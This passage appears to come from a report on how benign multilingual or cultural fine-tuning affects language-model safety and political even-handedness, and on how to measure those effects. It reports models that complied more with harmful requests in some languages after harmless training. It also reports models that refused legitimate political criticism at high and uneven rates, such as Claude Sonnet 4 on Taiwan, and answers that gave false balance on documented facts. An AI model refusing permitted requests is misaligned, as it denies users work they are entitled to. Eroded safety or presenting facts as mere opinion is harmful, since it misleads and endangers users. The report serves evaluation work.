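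Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, wrote 1,000 harmless examples in English, translated them into eight other languages and fine-tuned six small models on each language separately. They tested the models with 440 harmful requests in English and in the training language. Since the training content was the same, differences between the versions come from the language or the translation. Gemma 3 4B hardly changed after training in English. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. However, training in languages other than English generally made it comply with fewer harmful requests in English, so a team that tested only in English could have concluded that the model had become safer. Scores on general knowledge did not reliably predict these changes in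 compliance.

In that study each model learned from one language. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on a mixture balanced by language, with 600 harmless instructions each in English, Korean and Chinese. They used an automatic classifier to flag unsafe answers. The table shows the share of answers flagged before training and the change afterwards, in percentage points. Swahili was not in the training data.

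| Language | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, change | Harmless requests, change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9% | +0.9 | +3.7 |
| Korean | 5.2% | +12.7 | +5.5 |
| Chinese | 8.6% | +4.4 | +7.5 |
| Swahili | 6.2% | +0.3 | +2.5 |

The same amount of data had very different effects. The Korean rise was about as large when the team left out the Korean examples, so a developer cannot use the list of training languages to predict the damage.

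The last column suggests that the classifier reacted partly to the style of the new answers. If it overreacts equally to harmful and harmless requests, subtracting the last column from the one before it leaves a rise of 7.2 points in Korean and none in the other languages. People who read the Korean answers without knowing which model wrote them also found less harm than the classifier did. On one training run, the classifier measured a rise of 14.1 points, while three native speakers from outside the team found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4. One of the researchers, who also read Korean answers this way, found no statistically clear rise. The rise in Korean is probably real, but only about 40 to 75 per cent as large as the classifier measured.

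General damage to the model does not fully explain the rise in harmful answers. The fine-tuned model became worse at following instructions, dropping from 6.32 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, but random weight changes of the same size produced no detectable rise in harmful answers. Training on news summaries made the model better at summarising, yet it still raised the share of flagged Korean answers by 4.5 percentage points.

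Nikkumbh and colleagues tried two repairs. SafeGrad, which adjusts each training step to limit conflict with examples of refusals, reduced the Korean rise from 12.7 to 4.4 points. Adding five copies each of 47 refusals from the original model to the training data reduced the rise further, but the model then refused more harmless requests. That side effect could be serious for a geopolitical correction, because models are already uneven in refusing requests to criticise governments.

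Cultural training can also improve safety. Training on the preference data of Banerjee and colleagues did so for most of the models they tested. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise, and Safe* (2026) describes a more targeted method, Soteria, which adjusts about 3 per cent of a model's weights, in the parts most active for a given language. Soteria reduced the success rate of harmful requests in Bengali from 46 to 29 per cent without lowering general performance. Cultural data seems to help or harm safety depending on the training method and on whether the data includes examples of what to refuse.

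### When equal weight makes answers less accurate

Some knowledge scores rose and others fell after survey training, and retraining made R1 1776 somewhat less accurate than the original R1. Even a correction that works as designed can reduce accuracy if it gives equal weight to claims with unequal evidence, a problem called false balance.

Take two questions about Taiwan. Whether Taiwan should seek formal independence depends on how people weigh self-government, peace and national identity. Whether Taiwan's voters elect their president is a documented fact. Suppose a model answers "yes" to both with a probability of 0.98, and a developer fine-tunes it on 1,000 answers of "yes" and 1,000 of "no" to each question. If the model learns the proportions perfectly, both probabilities fall to 0.5:

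log-odds before = ln (0.98 / 0.02) = 3.9

log-odds after = ln (0.50 / 0.50) = 0

The two changes look identical in this measure. The model no longer pushes almost everyone towards one side on independence, but on the election it has gone from being right 98 per cent of the time to being right only half the time. A log-odds of 0 is a sensible target for Bladon and Bent's invented incidents, where the countries swap places and no record supports either, but it is the wrong target for a true statement.

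Even on independence, the result is poor, because half the users get a plain "yes" and half a plain "no", so each person still hears one side. Better training answers would set out both cases and the option of keeping things as they are, which a yes-or-no format leaves out. They would also separate the value question from the facts it depends on, such as who governs the island now.

Many questions mix facts with matters people disagree about. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example from the *Nature* study by Waight and colleagues. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it replied that China is not generally considered one. In Chinese, it replied that this depends on how one defines democracy. The Chinese answer gives less information about how China is governed, though it sounds more neutral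 and people do define the word differently. A more accurate answer would first state that opposition parties cannot compete for national power, then explain that the Chinese government calls its system democratic.

### What neutrality requires

The best argument for giving both sides equal weight is that otherwise somebody must decide which questions are settled. That person usually works for a company in one of the countries concerned and may mistake a national consensus for a fact. The choice of o3-mini-high as a neutral standard for judging DeepSeek-R1 shows how easily this can happen. Presenting both positions also lets readers decide for themselves.

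The main objection to giving each side equal weight is that any government could turn a fact into a controversy by denying it. Readers would also get a false impression of the evidence, even if the answer reported each side's beliefs correctly. This objection is persuasive for well-documented events, but the argument for equal weight is stronger where the evidence is thin or the question concerns values.

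A third position is to apply one standard to every country and accept the resulting verdicts. If two governments imprison their critics, the model should describe both as doing so, and if only one does, the model's answers about them should differ. This avoids false balance, but people still have to agree on the standard and the evidence.

In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the premise that companies do this speculative, whereas Calvert considers the refusal of models to criticise repressive governments a real problem. A rule against distortion would not by itself settle which answers are distorted, because people disagree about what is factual.

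### How ten models criticise leaders

The refusals that Calvert describes come from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the source of the refusal figures in Fortune. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content. In March 2026 it asked ten models, in English, for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The table gives the refusal rates that the Board reports for eight of the models.

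| Model | Maker's country | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | US | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | US | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | US | 0% | 0% |

The country where a model was made explains little here, since DeepSeek's models resemble Google's and Meta's. Local law does not explain everything either. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of the requests about Taiwan, where such criticism is legal, but only 7.5 per cent of those about the other permissive places. Some of the Board's other figures on Taiwan may be unreliable, because its table appears to attach six models' results to the wrong names. The table shows Gemini 3 Flash refusing 25 per cent of the requests about Taiwan,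 but the Board writes elsewhere that this model refused none. The averages would match if that figure belonged to DeepSeek-V3.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast all treated the two groups of countries about equally, but GPT-5.2 did so by refusing nearly a quarter of the requests. These results don't measure whether the flyers were accurate. A model could treat the kings of Thailand and Britain equally by writing equally harsh flyers that accuse both of jailing people for insulting them, but the accusation would be false in Britain. Accurate flyers would make different charges, and one might well be more damning than the other.

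The Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions. Models refused 41 per cent of these requests for both groups of countries. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast accounted for most of this difference. Llama recommended supporting several permissive governments but none of the restrictive ones, usually citing human rights as the reason not to. This unequal treatment could result from applying one standard to governments that behave differently, but Llama often cited "civic duty" as a reason to support the permissive governments, which is a different standard. Swapping the countries, as Bladon and Bent did, would test Llama's consistency.

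The models were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often because of the danger. The danger is real, and identical advice for Saudi Arabia and Chile would mislead people. But the question was whether there were good reasons to join a protest. An accurate answer would separate those reasons from the risk, because combining them favors governments that frighten their critics.

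The Board scored replies by its own view of what a good answer is, and counted a reply as a refusal if it gave supportive and critical views equally without saying yes or no. Anthropic, by contrast, trains Claude to be politically even-handed and would probably consider many such replies correct. A developer who adopted the Board's test unchanged could therefore end up training a model not to give the balanced answers that a correction was meant to produce.

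### What to measure before and after training

Developers can run some checks before training. Graham and colleagues put five of their training examples into the original model's prompt and asked it about other subjects. This took little compute and predicted the direction of many later shifts, though fine-tuning usually shifted answers further and sometimes changed answers that the prompt had not. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) aims to find examples in several languages that would weaken safeguards, so that developers can remove them before training.

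The remaining measurements need a baseline from the exact model that the developer starts with, followed by the same tests on the trained one.

| What to measure | How | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt between countries | Swapped incidents, both as forced choices and in free-form answers | Improvement only in the format used for training |
| Documented facts | Questions about every country involved, checked against records | Settled facts presented as two equal opinions |
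| Political criticism | The same requests about different governments | Refusals become equal because they all rise |
| Harmful requests | Every language that users speak, including those absent from training | A rise in one language that the average hides |
| Harmless requests | Refusals, and false alarms from the safety classifier | More refusals, or more alarms without more harm |
| Unrelated opinions | Domestic politics, health and taste, plus neutral controls | A consistent shift on subjects absent from training |
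| General ability | Reasoning and everyday tasks in each language | Losses outside English |

The developer needs to break the results down by country and language and compare them with those of a copy of the model trained for just as long on unbalanced data. Training each version several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

The tests must also be large enough to detect harm. Nikkumbh and colleagues used 291 harmful requests and three training runs and detected no change in English, but their margin of error included a rise of up to 3.8 percentage points, more than half the original rate of 6.9 per cent. A developer should decide before training how large a loss would be unacceptable, use enough questions to detect it, and have native speakers check a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
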